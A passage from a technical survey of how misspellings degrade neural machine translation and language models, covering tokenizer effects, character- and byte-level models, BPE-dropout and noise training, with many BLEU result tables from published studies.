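These rates are hard to compare with the losses in the 2017 and 2018 experiments. The spBLEU limit of 3 counts only complete collapses, so a translation whose score falls from 35 to 15 would not count. Guerreiro and colleagues also made small changes to each sentence, while Belinkov and Bisk misspelled two words in five. The averages from Guerreiro and colleagues combine misspellings with inserted tokens and capitalization errors, so there is no separate rate for typos. The results suggest that, by 2023, a slight change in the source rarely caused a large model to produce an unrelated sentence in a major language.

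### What a realistic number of errors would cost

Real English text from Reddit and Twitter has far fewer errors than Belinkov and Bisk's test material. The MTNT comments have about 2 errors per 100 tokens and the MultiLexNorm tweets have about 7 per 100 words, compared with about 40 in the German test.

A rough correction assumes that every error lowers the score by the same amount. charCNN's score on German fell from 34.8 to 14.0 with 40% of words misspelled, or roughly half a point for each 1%. At that rate, it would lose about 1 point with 2% of words misspelled.

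Belinkov and Bisk repeated the German test with errors in a growing share of the text, and their results allow a check on that assumption, but only for the other two systems. The table shows some of the BLEU scores for natural errors.

| Tokens with a natural error | Nematus | char2char |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.2 | 30.0 |
| 3.7% | 31.3 | 28.2 |
| 7.6% | 28.5 | 25.6 |
| 15.2% | 22.6 | 21.4 |
| 22.6% | 17.6 | 18.2 |
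| 37.8% | 10.7 | 12.7 |

Nematus lost the most per error at low error rates. It lost 3 points when 3.7% of tokens were misspelled, or 0.8 points for each 1% of tokens, compared with an average of 0.6 over the whole range. A straight line drawn back from the highest error rate therefore underestimates the loss at 2%, giving about 1.2 points where the curve gives 1.6. The char2char curve is closer to a straight line and gives a loss of about 1 point at 2%. If charCNN behaved like Nematus, its loss would be about 1.3 points.

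By the same method, Nematus would lose about 1.7 points and char2char about 1.1 at the Reddit error rate, and about 5 and 4 points at the rate for English tweets. For edited news, with about 0.2 errors per 100 tokens, the losses would be too small to measure. These estimates are approximate because they apply English error rates to German systems. In the human judgments that Kocmi and colleagues collected, people agree with a BLEU gap of 1.4 points about 70% of the time, so the Reddit loss is near the lower limit of what readers would notice, while a loss of 5 points is plainly visible.

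"Break" accurately describes what happened to these systems at a misspelling rate of 40%, but at ordinary rates they got only somewhat worse. These results apply only to systems from 2017 and early 2018, since Peters and Martins later measured much smaller losses in newer models.

However, an average over the whole test set doesn't show how unevenly the damage is spread. The German test sentences average about 19 words. If 2.2% of words contain an error and the errors fall at random, about a third of the sentences contain at least one. Nematus's average loss of 1.7 points would then come entirely from that third, which would lose roughly 5 points.

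The curve also suggests that a German word with a slip like the one in "recieve" was nearly as useless to Nematus as a word with all its letters shuffled. In the first table, Nematus scored 10.7 with natural errors and 0.3 with full scrambling, but the natural errors changed 38% of the tokens and the scrambling changed 77%. When scrambling also changed 38% of the tokens, Nematus scored 8.5, about 2 points below its score with natural errors. char2char made better use of the remaining letters, scoring 12.7 with natural errors and 8.4 with scrambling when each changed 38% of the tokens. Heigold and colleagues found losses of similar size with other systems, other noise and news text. Their subword system lost 15.5 points when random replacements damaged about a quarter of the words, and Nematus lost 17.7 when 26% of tokens had natural errors.

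The estimates for text with few misspellings leave out some kinds of error. Belinkov and Bisk's small table of German errors probably covers mostly common words, so it can't show how typos in the names of people, drugs or streets affect translation. A wrong name may lower a sentence's BLEU score very little and still make the translation useless.

Error rates also vary a lot between writers, so an average of 2% can come from many people who make almost no mistakes and a few who make one in every line. Someone writing in a language they are still learning might misspell one word in seven, close to the 15% row in the table, where Nematus lost about a third of its clean score.

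## How a typo enters a model

A translation model has direct access to the letters in a sentence only if letters are its units. The tokenizer replaces each unit with its number in the fixed list, and the network uses that number to look up the unit's vector in an embedding table. The vectors start out random, and training adjusts them. The vectors of two units that differ by a single letter start out no more alike than those of any other two, and they become similar only if the training text uses the units in similar ways. The damage a typo does therefore depends on which units it puts in place of the right ones.

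### Whole words and subwords

A word-level model has no vector for "beuatiful", so the tokenizer replaces it with the unknown-word placeholder. The network then receives the same vector for "beuatiful", "recieve" and a rare surname, and only the rest of the sentence can suggest which was meant. The typo changes only the vector at its own position. If the typo spells another word, as with "form" for "from", the model receives the wrong word's vector, with no placeholder to mark the error.

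A subword model almost never needs the placeholder, but it can split one word into several misleading pieces. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) describes how byte-pair encoding splits a word once its list of merges is complete. The tokenizer breaks the word into letters, then repeatedly joins the neighboring pair that is highest in the list, until no neighboring pair is in the list. The table follows this procedure for an invented list of nine merges and leaves out the special symbol that marks the end of a word.

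| Merge, in order of priority | beautiful | beuatiful |
|---|---|---|
| Start | b e a u t i f u l | b e u a t i f u l |
| 1. a + t | no change | b e u at i f u l |
| 2. b + e | be a u t i f u l | be u at i f u l |
| 3. t + i | be a u ti f u l | no change |
| 4. f + u | be a u ti fu l | be u at i fu l |
| 5. fu + l | be a u ti ful | be u at i ful |
| 6. a + u | be au ti ful | no change |
| 7. be + au | beau ti ful | no change |
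| 8. ti + ful | beau tiful | no change |
| 9. beau + tiful | beautiful | no change |

The correct word becomes one unit and the misspelled one becomes five: "be", "u", "at", "i" and "ful". The swap put the a next to the t, and the very common pair "at" formed first. That used up the t that "ti" needed, so the swap also changed how letters outside the swapped pair were grouped. Two of the five pieces, "be" and "at", are also common English words, and only "ful" gives any hint of the meaning.

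Real tokenizers behave in much the same way. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) lists what several of them do with "doctor" and the typo "doctro". The first three rows show subword tokenizers from well-known language models. The last row shows a tokenizer that works with bytes, which for English text are the same as letters.

| Tokenizer | doctor | doctro |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT | doctor | doc, tro |
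| Llama-3.2 | doctor | do, ct, ro |
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct, ro |
| ByT5 | d, o, c, t, o, r | d, o, c, t, r, o |

The pieces of a misspelled word are hard to interpret partly because they seldom appear in the model's training data. BPE keeps frequent words whole, so even a common string of letters seldom appears as a separate unit. Provilkov and colleagues found that in an English–French model, the units with vectors most similar to that of "comptroll" included "icial", "supervis" and "yugosl", which are fragments of other rare words. A typo in a common word replaces that word's vector with poorly trained ones like these.

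A typo changes a word's letters and also splits the word into more tokens. The tokenizer turns "young" into one token, for example, but "youneg" into "you" and "neg". *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) separates the two effects with a control that splits correctly spelled words into as many tokens as their misspelled versions have. Any remaining difference between the typo and the control comes from the wrong letters.

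Tokenizers can also split correctly spelled words oddly. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) notes that a tokenizer may cut "unhappiness" into "unh", "app" and "iness". In Turkish, Altıntaş and colleagues found cases where the misspelling was tokenized better than the correct word. Two tokenizers split the correct "saatteki" ("in the hour") into "sa", "atte" and "ki", but the misspelled "saatdeki" into "saat", "de" and "ki", which are the word's actual parts. The mBERT tokenizer replaced the correct "ineğin" ("the cow's") with the unknown-word placeholder but split the misspelled "inekin" into two ordinary pieces.

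Very frequent typos may not cause this problem. A tokenizer trained on web text that often contains "teh" will probably give it a single token, and the model can then learn that "teh" means "the", just as it learns a synonym.

Tokenization doesn't explain every failure. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is", six of their fourteen models switched to a wrong answer, even though both words are single tokens with well-learned vectors.

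### Letters and bytes

A character-level model receives "doctro" as the same sequence as "doctor" with two units swapped. A byte-level model is similar, but its units are the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text. An ordinary Latin letter takes one byte, while many letters in other scripts take two or three. ByT5, the best-known byte-level model, has a vocabulary of only 259 units.

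A typo may leave the letters nearly the same, but the network processes them in groups. In the charCNN system of Belinkov and Bisk, 1,000 filters each respond to patterns of six neighboring letters, and the network keeps only each filter's strongest response in the word. "Beautiful" contains four such windows: "beauti", "eautif", "autifu" and "utiful". In "beuatiful" they become "beuati", "euatif", "uatifu" and "atiful". All four have changed, so a filter that learned to respond to "beauti" in clean text no longer has that window to match. In a longer word, the same swap would leave some windows unchanged.

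### Whether smaller units help

Peters and Martins explain that smaller units are expected to be more robust because a typo changes a sequence of letters or bytes only slightly but can replace a subword model's units with completely different ones. They add that the evidence is mixed. It was also mixed in 2017 and 2018, when character input clearly helped Heigold and colleagues' system but gave Belinkov and Bisk's little protection. These systems also differed in design and training data, so the results don't isolate the effect of the units.

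Later work on classification tasks found clearer advantages for letter-based models. *CharacterBERT* (2020) compares the language model BERT, which uses subwords, with a version that computes each word's vector from its letters. On clean text, the two were less than 1 point apart on F1, a measure of accuracy, when judging how pairs of medical sentences relate. When 40% of the words in the test set had a letter added, removed, replaced or swapped, the letter-based model was about 5 points ahead. Both models improved when the training data contained errors too, but the letter-based one kept its lead.

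*MANTa* (2022) compares the subword model T5 with ByT5 and a third model that learns its own way of grouping bytes. It tests them on text with bytes deleted, replaced or inserted at 5%, 10% or 15% of positions. When the errors appeared only at test time, the three models performed about equally well. When the models were also trained on noisy text, the two byte-based models adapted at every noise level, while T5's performance fell quickly.

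This result fits the mechanism. A byte model trained on clean text has learned letter patterns from correctly spelled words, so it isn't especially good at handling misspelled ones. Once it trains on misspelled examples, it can use the regularity of typos, since the change from "doctor" to "doctro" resembles the change from "actor" to "actro". A subword model has to learn a separate set of pieces for each typo. CharacterBERT's lead without training on misspellings fits this explanation less well, though the tasks, models and kinds of noise were different.

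Altıntaş and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison. They trained fourteen language models of about a billion parameters each, with the same design, starting values and mix of training text but different tokenizers taken from existing models. Their "ByT5" is therefore a new model that uses ByT5's units. They tested all fourteen on simple multiple-choice questions in five languages, with errors added by native speakers, and measured the share of its clean accuracy that each model lost:

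relative drop = (clean accuracy − accuracy with errors) / clean accuracy

| Error type | Bytes (ByT5) | Subwords (Llama-3.2) | Average of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English spelling mistakes | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| English keyboard errors | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| English typos such as "doctro" | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| English deleted letters | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Turkish spelling mistakes | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
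| Turkish keyboard errors | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Turkish typos | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The byte-based model did well with spelling mistakes and deleted letters in English, but it was no better than average with keyboard errors and typos. Its advantage in Turkish was consistent. Turkish builds long words from many endings, and the Llama-3.2 tokenizer splits a Turkish word into 2.4 tokens on average, compared with 1.3 for an English word.

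The individual figures are rough because the English part of the test has only about 28 questions for each kind of change (1,180 questions across 42 kinds). The gap between 0.17 and 0.08 amounts to two or three questions, so the pattern across several rows is more reliable than any one figure.

Subword tokenizers also differ from one another. TokenMonster, whose 32,000 units come only from English text, had the best average over all the kinds of change. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that it does well because it limits the number of ways the same word can be split. But it had the lowest accuracy on clean English questions, at 88% against an average of 95%. The byte-based model was second lowest at 90%.

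They conclude that the choice of tokenizer affects robustness more than model size does, except under noise. With the same Llama-3.2 tokenizer, the relative drop under English noise, which covers typos and scanning errors, fell from 0.20 at 300 million parameters to 0.15 at one billion and 0.09 at seven billion. Across the fourteen tokenizers tested at one billion parameters, the drop ranged from 0.10 to 0.19. For ordinary typos, a larger model therefore helped about as much as a better tokenizer.

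Larger byte-based models can do well on noisy text. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) presents a model that groups bytes into patches of varying length. On a noisy version of HellaSwag, a test of picking the most plausible continuation of a passage, the model scored on average 8 points higher than a subword model trained on the same data. It also beat Llama 3.1, which was trained on far more data.

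### The cost of longer sequences

A byte-level model needs many more positions for the same text. In the tests by Altıntaş and colleagues, the byte tokenizer used 4.4 units per English word and 7.7 per Farsi word, while the other thirteen tokenizers used between 1.1 and 1.8 per English word. *Word-Level Representation From Bytes For Language Modeling* (2022) reports that on MNLI, a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, subword models usually need 128 positions and byte-level models more than 1,000. A transformer compares every position with every other, so eight times the length means about 64 times as many comparisons.

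A byte-based model also sees less text for the same number of training tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues trained each model on 100 billion tokens, which came to 452 gigabytes of text with the Llama-3.2 tokenizer but only 100 gigabytes with bytes. This may explain part of the byte-based model's lower accuracy on clean questions.

Researchers disagree on whether byte-level models are generally worse on clean text. *Word-Level Representation From Bytes* describes ByT5 as slower and also worse in performance, while Altıntaş and colleagues cite the ByT5 paper as evidence that bytes can match or beat subwords. Smaller units also give an attacker more ways to alter the input, which later sections discuss.

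A finished subword model can also be converted to assign probabilities to bytes. Altıntaş and colleagues tried this on their model with the Gemma-2 tokenizer. The average relative drop shrank from 0.26 to 0.17, but accuracy on clean questions fell from 86% to 65%, and the drop under English noise stayed at 0.16.

Some designs keep subwords or word-sized units but add information about letters. In *Char2Subword*, Aguilar, McCann and colleagues (2020) replaced BERT's embedding table with a module that computes each subword's vector from its characters, and they report that it is robust to misspellings. *A Vocabulary-Free Multilingual Neural Tokenizer for End-to-End Task Learning* (2022) describes a network that learns where to split words without a fixed vocabulary. Its performance fell as the number of misspelled words grew, but it stayed ahead of the other tokenizers it was compared with,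 even though a standard subword tokenizer split "swiming" better. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) gives a model information about how its units are spelled. This improved scores on standard tests for models of 40 million to 800 million parameters, and the models could count the r's in "strawberry". The gain may not carry over to typos, because recognizing a misspelled word is a different task from spelling out a known unit.

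### Averaging the letters

Another approach is to build a word's vector so that certain errors can't change it. Sperduti and Moreo's survey treats methods that ignore the order of characters as one family of remedies. The simplest is meanChar, which Belinkov and Bisk designed for their experiments. It averages the vectors of a word's letters:

v(word) = (e(c₁) + e(c₂) + … + e(cₙ)) / n

where e(c) is the vector of letter c and n is the number of letters. The rest of the system resembles charCNN. Addition gives the same total in any order, so every scrambled form of a word has exactly the same vector as the correct form. The table compares the BLEU scores of the two systems, both trained on clean text. "Scrambled" means that all the letters of every word are shuffled.

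| Language and system | Clean | Scrambled | Keyboard Typo | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, charCNN | 42.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| French, meanChar | 34.3 | 34.3 | 4.3 | 12.6 |
| German, charCNN | 34.8 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| German, meanChar | 27.5 | 27.5 | 3.3 | 9.4 |
| Czech, charCNN | 26.0 | 1.5 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Czech, meanChar | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

On scrambled French and German, meanChar beat charCNN by a wide margin, but it lost 7 or 8 points on clean text. That is a larger loss than many typos would cause in an ordinary system at realistic error rates. Part of it probably comes from words made of the same letters. meanChar gives the French words "chien" (dog) and "niche" (kennel) the same vector, so it can distinguish them only by the neighboring words.

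Averaging letter vectors protects meanChar against a narrow range of errors. Replacing one letter in a five-letter word changes only a fifth of the average, yet keyboard typos lowered the French score to 4.3, half of charCNN's. This is probably because the averages lie close together, so a small shift can bring a word nearer to a different one. Natural errors also hurt meanChar more than charCNN. Most of the German errors that Belinkov and Bisk sorted by hand involved sounds or missing letters, and averaging doesn't protect against those.

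In Czech, meanChar scored 3.7 even on clean text, so it had barely learned to translate. Belinkov and Bisk suggest that Czech's complex word forms may be responsible. The size of the training set may also have contributed, since Czech had the smallest, with 122,000 sentence pairs against 235,000 for French. Belinkov and Bisk had more success with charCNN after training it on several kinds of noise at once, which the next section covers.

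### Pictures of text

Salesky and colleagues (2021), cited by Peters and Martins, took a more radical approach and trained translation models on images of text. Their system computes vectors from strips of the image, so it needs no list of source units, and letters that look alike produce similar strips. This should help most with errors that readers barely notice, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin one, which a tokenizer treats as a different character. The models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained lost 11% of their accuracy on average when such look-alikes replaced English letters, and the one with the Aya tokenizer lost 28%. Images should help less when a typo puts a letter of a different shape into the word.

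### Splitting words at random during training

Provilkov and colleagues kept BPE and changed only how a model is trained. Their method, BPE-dropout, ignores each available merge with a small probability p, usually 0.1, at each step of splitting a training word. With the invented list above, "beautiful" would stay whole a little under four times in five. Otherwise it might be split into "beau" and "tiful", or into "beau", "ti" and "ful". The model is therefore trained on these pieces inside a common word whose meaning it can learn well. After training, the tokenizer goes back to ordinary BPE.

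In the robustness test, each source word had a 10% chance of having one letter deleted, inserted or replaced. None of the models had trained on misspellings. The table gives BLEU scores, with the number of training sentence pairs in brackets.

| Translation | BPE, clean | BPE, misspelled | BPE-dropout, clean | BPE-dropout, misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German (4.5 million) | 27.4 | 24.5 | 28.0 | 26.0 |
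| German–English (4.5 million) | 32.7 | 29.7 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| English–French (4 million) | 33.4 | 30.3 | 33.9 | 32.1 |
| English–French (16 million) | 34.4 | 31.2 | 34.8 | 32.9 |

Standard BPE lost about 3 points each time, while BPE-dropout lost between 1.7 and 2.2, a reduction of between a quarter and almost half. BPE-dropout also raised scores on clean text. The vectors changed as expected from the mechanism. The nearest neighbors of "comptroll" became "comptrollership", "comptroller" and other words with similar spelling.

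The method adds computation mostly during training. Sentences were about 1.25 times longer on average and most models needed more training steps, while translation took only about 3% longer. Too high a value of p hurts translation, because the model trains on nearly single letters but translates from ordinary subwords. On the largest French set, random splitting in both languages lowered the clean score to 33.7, compared with 34.4 for standard BPE, so Provilkov and colleagues recommend applying it only to the source side when there is a lot of data. The method has to be used during training, so adding it to an existing large model takes a lot of computation.

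## Training on noisy text

BPE-dropout changes how a model's training words are split but leaves their spelling alone. Noise training puts misspellings into the training text. The engineer takes a parallel corpus, misspells some words in the source sentences and leaves the human translations as they are. Ordinary training raises log p(y | x) for each source sentence x and its translation y. Noise training raises

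log p(y | x̃), with x̃ drawn from q(x̃ | x)

where q is the chosen source of noise and x̃ is the misspelled sentence it produces. If the English source reads "they recieve letters" and the German translation is still "sie erhalten Briefe", the network gets evidence that clean text almost never provides, namely that "recieve" goes with "erhalten".

Most of the work is in choosing q, which means picking the kinds of error, their mix, and the share of words to misspell. The misspelled sentences can replace the clean ones or be added to them. A program can misspell the corpus once, or start again from the clean text on each pass so that the model rarely trains on the same version of a sentence twice. Differences in these choices probably explain much of the disagreement about how well noise training works.

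### Belinkov and Bisk's experiments

For each kind of noise, Belinkov and Bisk made one misspelled copy of the training set and trained the model on that copy alone. To mix kinds of noise, they picked one kind at random for each sentence. The table gives BLEU scores on French for charCNN, the system that computes a word's vector from its letters. The average also includes a sixth test set, Middle Random.

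| Noise in training | Clean | Swap | Fully Random | Keyboard Typo | Natural errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 | 15.0 |
| Swap | 39.0 | 42.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| Fully Random | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 | 29.6 |
| Keyboard Typo | 38.5 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 | 19.1 |
| Natural errors | 28.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 | 15.5 |
| Fully Random + Keyboard Typo | 39.2 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 18.7 | 35.5 |
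| Fully Random + Keyboard Typo + natural errors | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 35.7 |

Each model regained performance on the kind of noise it was trained on. A model trained on fully scrambled words scored 39.7 on such text, while the model trained on clean text scored 1.7. Training on the harsher kind of scrambling also made models robust to the milder kind, but training on the milder kind did not make them robust to the harsher one.

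Training on scrambled words did not help with keyboard typos, and no synthetic noise helped much with natural errors. The French model trained on full scrambling scored 16.6 on natural errors, slightly below the 17.4 of the model with no noise training. The same training raised the German score by half a point and lowered the Czech score by 2 points. In early 2017, Heigold and colleagues had similarly found that their models degraded on any kind of synthetic noise other than the one they were trained on.

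The model trained on all three kinds of noise had the best average in every language, but in French it lost 5.6 points on clean text. The average also overstates the result, because three of the six test sets contain scrambled words of some kind, and a model that can read scrambled words can already do well on half of them. Training on Fully Random and Keyboard Typo alone gave almost the same French average, 35.5, although the score on natural errors was 13 points lower.

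The three-way model also handled the jumbled chain message better. It produced a sentence about a study of Cambridge University, but it included the words "it doesn't matter which technology in a word is going to get the letters". Noise training helped meanChar, the system that averages letter vectors, much less. Its French score on natural errors rose from 12.6 to 27.5 after training on natural errors, but fell to 2.8 after training on all three kinds of noise at once.

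Belinkov and Bisk asked how charCNN could cope with scrambled words when its filters respond to letters in a particular order. They guessed that different filters specialize in different kinds of noise. If a filter's weights are nearly equal at all six letter positions it covers, it roughly averages the letters and ignores their order. So they measured how much each filter's weights varied across the six positions, and averaged the result over all 1,000 filters. The weights varied very little in the model trained on scrambled words, which had in effect learned to average letters as meanChar does. They varied a lot in the models trained on keyboard typos or natural errors, and by an intermediate amount in the model trained on all three kinds of noise.

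This explains the scrambling result well, but it is weak evidence for specialization, because an intermediate average could come from a mix of filters that ignore order and filters that don't, or from 1,000 filters that are all moderately sensitive to order.

### The same misspellings in training and testing

Models trained on natural errors scored well, at 36.0 in French and 34.6 in German, but the misspellings in the training and test text came from the same tables. The German table has only about 3,400 misspellings, and Belinkov and Bisk used it to replace 37% of the 4 million words in the training text, so the model saw each listed misspelling more than 400 times on average. With that many examples, the model learns a misspelling such as "Trozdem" just as it learns a correctly spelled word.

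Belinkov and Bisk acknowledge the overlap in a footnote. They report that the share of test words missing from the matching training set was about the same for natural errors as for clean text, and higher for every kind of synthetic noise. They mention this to show that the noise had not made the test easier. But it also means that the model was about as likely to have seen a word in the natural-error test as one in the clean test, so the scores on synthetic noise are better evidence that a model can handle misspellings it has never seen.

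The natural-error result is still useful, because a system that has learned the most common misspellings of common words will handle many real typos. But the result doesn't show how the system would perform on misspellings that aren't in the table. A stricter test would keep some misspellings of each word out of the training text.

Replacing words with misspellings from a table probably also explains why these models did so badly on clean text. The French model trained on natural errors scored 28.8 on clean text, 7 points below its score on misspelled text and nearly 14 below the clean-trained model. The procedure replaced every word in the table each time it occurred, so a model trained this way on English would see "recieve" and "accross" thousands of times and "receive" and "across" hardly ever. Leaving some words correct would probably have avoided most of this loss.

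### Deleting and inserting letters

Karpukhin and colleagues used natural errors only for testing. They argued that collecting real errors for every language takes a lot of work, and that the errors people make differ between groups and periods. Their training noise left 60% of the words in a source sentence unchanged. The other 40% received one error each, split equally among deleted letters, inserted letters, letters replaced by random ones, and swaps of two neighboring letters. The program drew new errors on every pass through the data. The table gives BLEU scores for German as the share of test words with natural errors increases.

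| Test words misspelled | Clean training | Noise training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.2 | 33.5 | −0.7 |
| 2.4% | 32.7 | 33.0 | +0.2 |
| 9.7% | 27.9 | 31.3 | +3.4 |
| 39.4% | 12.5 | 23.3 | +10.9 |

At the highest error rate, noise training recovered half of the drop in the German model's score, 28% of the drop in the French model's and 21% of the drop in the Czech model's. It had little effect on clean text, where the French score rose by 0.3 points and the Czech score fell by 0.4.

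The gains are much smaller at ordinary error rates. In the German results, noise training starts to help when roughly 2% of the words are misspelled, which is about the rate in the English Reddit comments of MTNT. Karpukhin and colleagues also tested on MTNT with no added errors. Noise training raised the French–English score from 23.6 to 24.1 but lowered the English–French score from 21.1 to 20.6.

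They call this finding preliminary because they tried few noise settings. They think that misspellings are only a small part of what makes Reddit comments hard to translate, and that many of the unusual spellings are far from the standard form. French speakers write "catho" for "catholique", for example, and training on single-letter errors does not prepare a model to recognize a word with half its letters missing. The German table suggests that noise training would have helped little on MTNT even if typos had been the only problem.

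### Why the two papers disagree

Belinkov and Bisk found that synthetic noise in training hardly helped with natural errors, while Karpukhin and colleagues found that it helped a great deal. Their German tests were similar, with 40% and 39% of words misspelled and error lists that drew partly on the same Wikipedia edits. However, they trained with different kinds and amounts of noise and used different translation networks.

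Karpukhin and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the kinds of error. They tested this on German with the maximum rate of natural errors, training first with one kind of noise at a time and then with all kinds but one. A model trained without noise scored 12.5.

| Kind of error | BLEU with only this kind | BLEU with all kinds except this one |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.4 | 15.0 |
| Insertion | 15.0 | 18.8 |
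| Substitution | 12.0 | 20.2 |
| Swap | 14.0 | 23.1 |
| All four kinds | 23.3 | – |

Deletion matters most by both measures. Without it, the mix gains only 2.5 points over clean training. Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic rules never delete a letter, although about a third of the German errors they sorted were missing letters, and their best synthetic mix for German gained 1.6 points. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions also help because, like insertions, they change the distances between the other letters and so force the filters to tolerate letters in unexpected positions.

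The table doesn't compare equal amounts of noise. Training text with a single kind of noise had errors in only 10% of words, while text with the full mix had them in 40%, so some of the full mix's advantage may come from the greater amount of noise. The kinds of noise also seem to reinforce one another, since substitution on its own made the model half a point worse, but leaving it out of the mix made the model 3 points worse.

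The amount of noise differed even more between the two papers. Keyboard Typo and Fully Random damage almost every word, so a model trained on them has to infer each word's meaning with few correct words around it. Karpukhin and colleagues leave six words in ten intact, so the model can use them to work out the others. It also still trains on correct spellings, which probably explains why its score on clean text barely changed.

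The network is the least likely cause. Belinkov and Bisk used recurrent layers and Karpukhin and colleagues used a transformer, but both computed word vectors from letters with similar filters, and their scores on clean German text were less than a point apart. However, neither group trained its own network on the other's noise. The evidence for deletion is good, but how much the amount of noise matters by comparison remains an open question.

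### Imitating Reddit

Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise*, tried to imitate more of the ways Reddit comments differ from edited prose. They took a French–English model trained on European Parliament debates and trained it further on 100,000 sentence pairs to which they had added noise. In one version they used rules to add or drop a letter in 4% of words and to insert stray function words, swear words and emoticons at lower rates. Unlike the other groups, they did this to the English side as well.

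In another version they used two translation models to translate the French sentences into English and back into French. The result was clumsier and more informal French, which they paired with the original English. In a refinement of this method, they also began each input sentence with a tag that named its source, so they could ask for French in the style of MTNT. The table gives BLEU scores on the MTNT test set before and after a final round of training on about 19,000 real MTNT sentence pairs.

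| Continued training on | BLEU | BLEU after MTNT training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.4 | 23.7 |
| Clean TED talks | 10.9 | 24.1 |
| Rule-made noise | 13.5 | 25.1 |
| Round-trip French | 18.7 | 24.8 |
| Round-trip French in the style of MTNT | 20.5 | 25.8 |

Training on rule-made noise alone made the model slightly worse on Reddit comments. When training on real Reddit data followed, the noise added 1.3 points, although clean TED talks accounted for 0.4 of those points. The best round-trip method gained 6 points without direct training on MTNT, which Vaibhav and colleagues attribute to the quality of the noise. But the two models that produced the round-trip French had been trained on MTNT, so they could have passed on its vocabulary and style. After direct training on MTNT, the method's advantage shrank to 2 points. Real Reddit data alone added 9 points, more than any kind of artificial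 noise.

### The WMT robustness tasks

Competition systems give a further check, because their developers keep whatever raises the score. In 2019, WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, held a robustness task with new Reddit comments in the style of MTNT. *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (Li, Michel and colleagues, 2019) reports 23 submissions from 11 teams, in both directions between English and French and between English and Japanese.

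*Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task* (Bérard, Calapodescu and Roux, 2019) describes the systems that had the best BLEU score in all four directions, with 47.9 from French to English against 25.6 for the organizers' baseline. The team collected misspelled variants of known words from untranslated Reddit comments and wrote rules for common confusions, such as "your" for "you're" and French "sa" for "ça". They used these to misspell a copy of part of the training data, which they added to the clean data.

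They report that this and their other measures against noise had "little to no impact on BLEU scores". Most of the gains came from other changes. A French–English model trained on unfiltered data scored 34.4 on the MTNT test set and produced 46 hallucinations. Removing sentence pairs in the wrong language and pairs with mismatched lengths raised the score to 39.6 and reduced the hallucinations to 10. In their final system, adding MTNT pairs and tags that identified each corpus raised the score from 39.1 to 43.1. Back-translation (turning English text into French with another model to make extra training pairs) and noise together added another 1.2 points. In the English–French direction, changing the style of quotation marks in the output added 5 points.

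This is limited evidence against noise training for Reddit comments. Li and colleagues note that the Naver team, Bérard and colleagues, gave no detailed breakdown of what each method contributed. The team says that the problems were too rare for BLEU to measure, since its test set had only 5 emojis and 36 unusually capitalized words. It expected a gain on a test with more errors, such as the one Karpukhin and colleagues used. The team also tagged each misspelled training sentence as noise but every test sentence as real text, so the model may have learned to expect misspellings only after the noise tag.

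Li and colleagues looked at individual words and found clearer benefits from another of Naver's measures. Naver's system lowercased all words and marked capitals with separate symbols, and it did much better than its rivals on words written entirely in capitals. A measure can therefore improve the sentences it affects without noticeably changing the average score.

The 2020 task moved further from the training data, using comments by Wikipedia editors, Reddit posts and transcribed speech. In the first phase, the teams had no examples from these sources. Specia, Li and colleagues (2020) say in *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* that only two teams made specific efforts toward robustness. Naver added synthetic noise to its source sentences and used BPE-dropout. This helped with noisy text but not with unfamiliar subjects and styles. LIMSI, a French laboratory,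 trained small extra layers on noisy data, but these did worse than layers trained on ordinary web text.

Specia and colleagues sum this up as "no success" from adding noise, which is harsher than their own account of the Naver system. The ranking supports them in a broader sense. Among the competing teams, OPPO had the best first-phase BLEU score on three of the five test sets without doing anything specific for robustness. A commercial online system beat most entries, and the organizers point out that such systems train on a wide variety of text.

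### The cost on clean text

Training on noisy text can make a system worse on clean sentences, which form most of its input. The loss seems to depend mainly on how much correct text the model still sees. Belinkov and Bisk trained their models only on misspelled copies, and those trained on the three-way mix lost between 3.5 and 5.6 points on clean text, depending on the language. Karpukhin and colleagues kept 60% of words correct, and their models lost less than 1 point. Vaibhav and colleagues varied the amount of rule-generated noise and found that the score on clean comments about the news fell roughly linearly as they added more, with swear words lowering the score most.

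*Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French* shows the trade-off most clearly. To translate damaged Coptic manuscripts, Chaoui and Khoury (2025) fine-tuned a multilingual model on Bible verses with simulated damage. In a corrupted verse, each letter had a 2% chance of disappearing, a 2% chance of changing places with its neighbor and a 10% chance of turning into a similar-looking letter. They varied the share of corrupted verses in the training data and scored the translations with COMET.

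| Verses corrupted in training | COMET, clean test | COMET, every test verse corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.731 | 0.579 |
| 10% | 0.733 | 0.665 |
| 30% | 0.727 | 0.675 |
| 50% | 0.723 | 0.683 |
| 100% | 0.719 | 0.688 |

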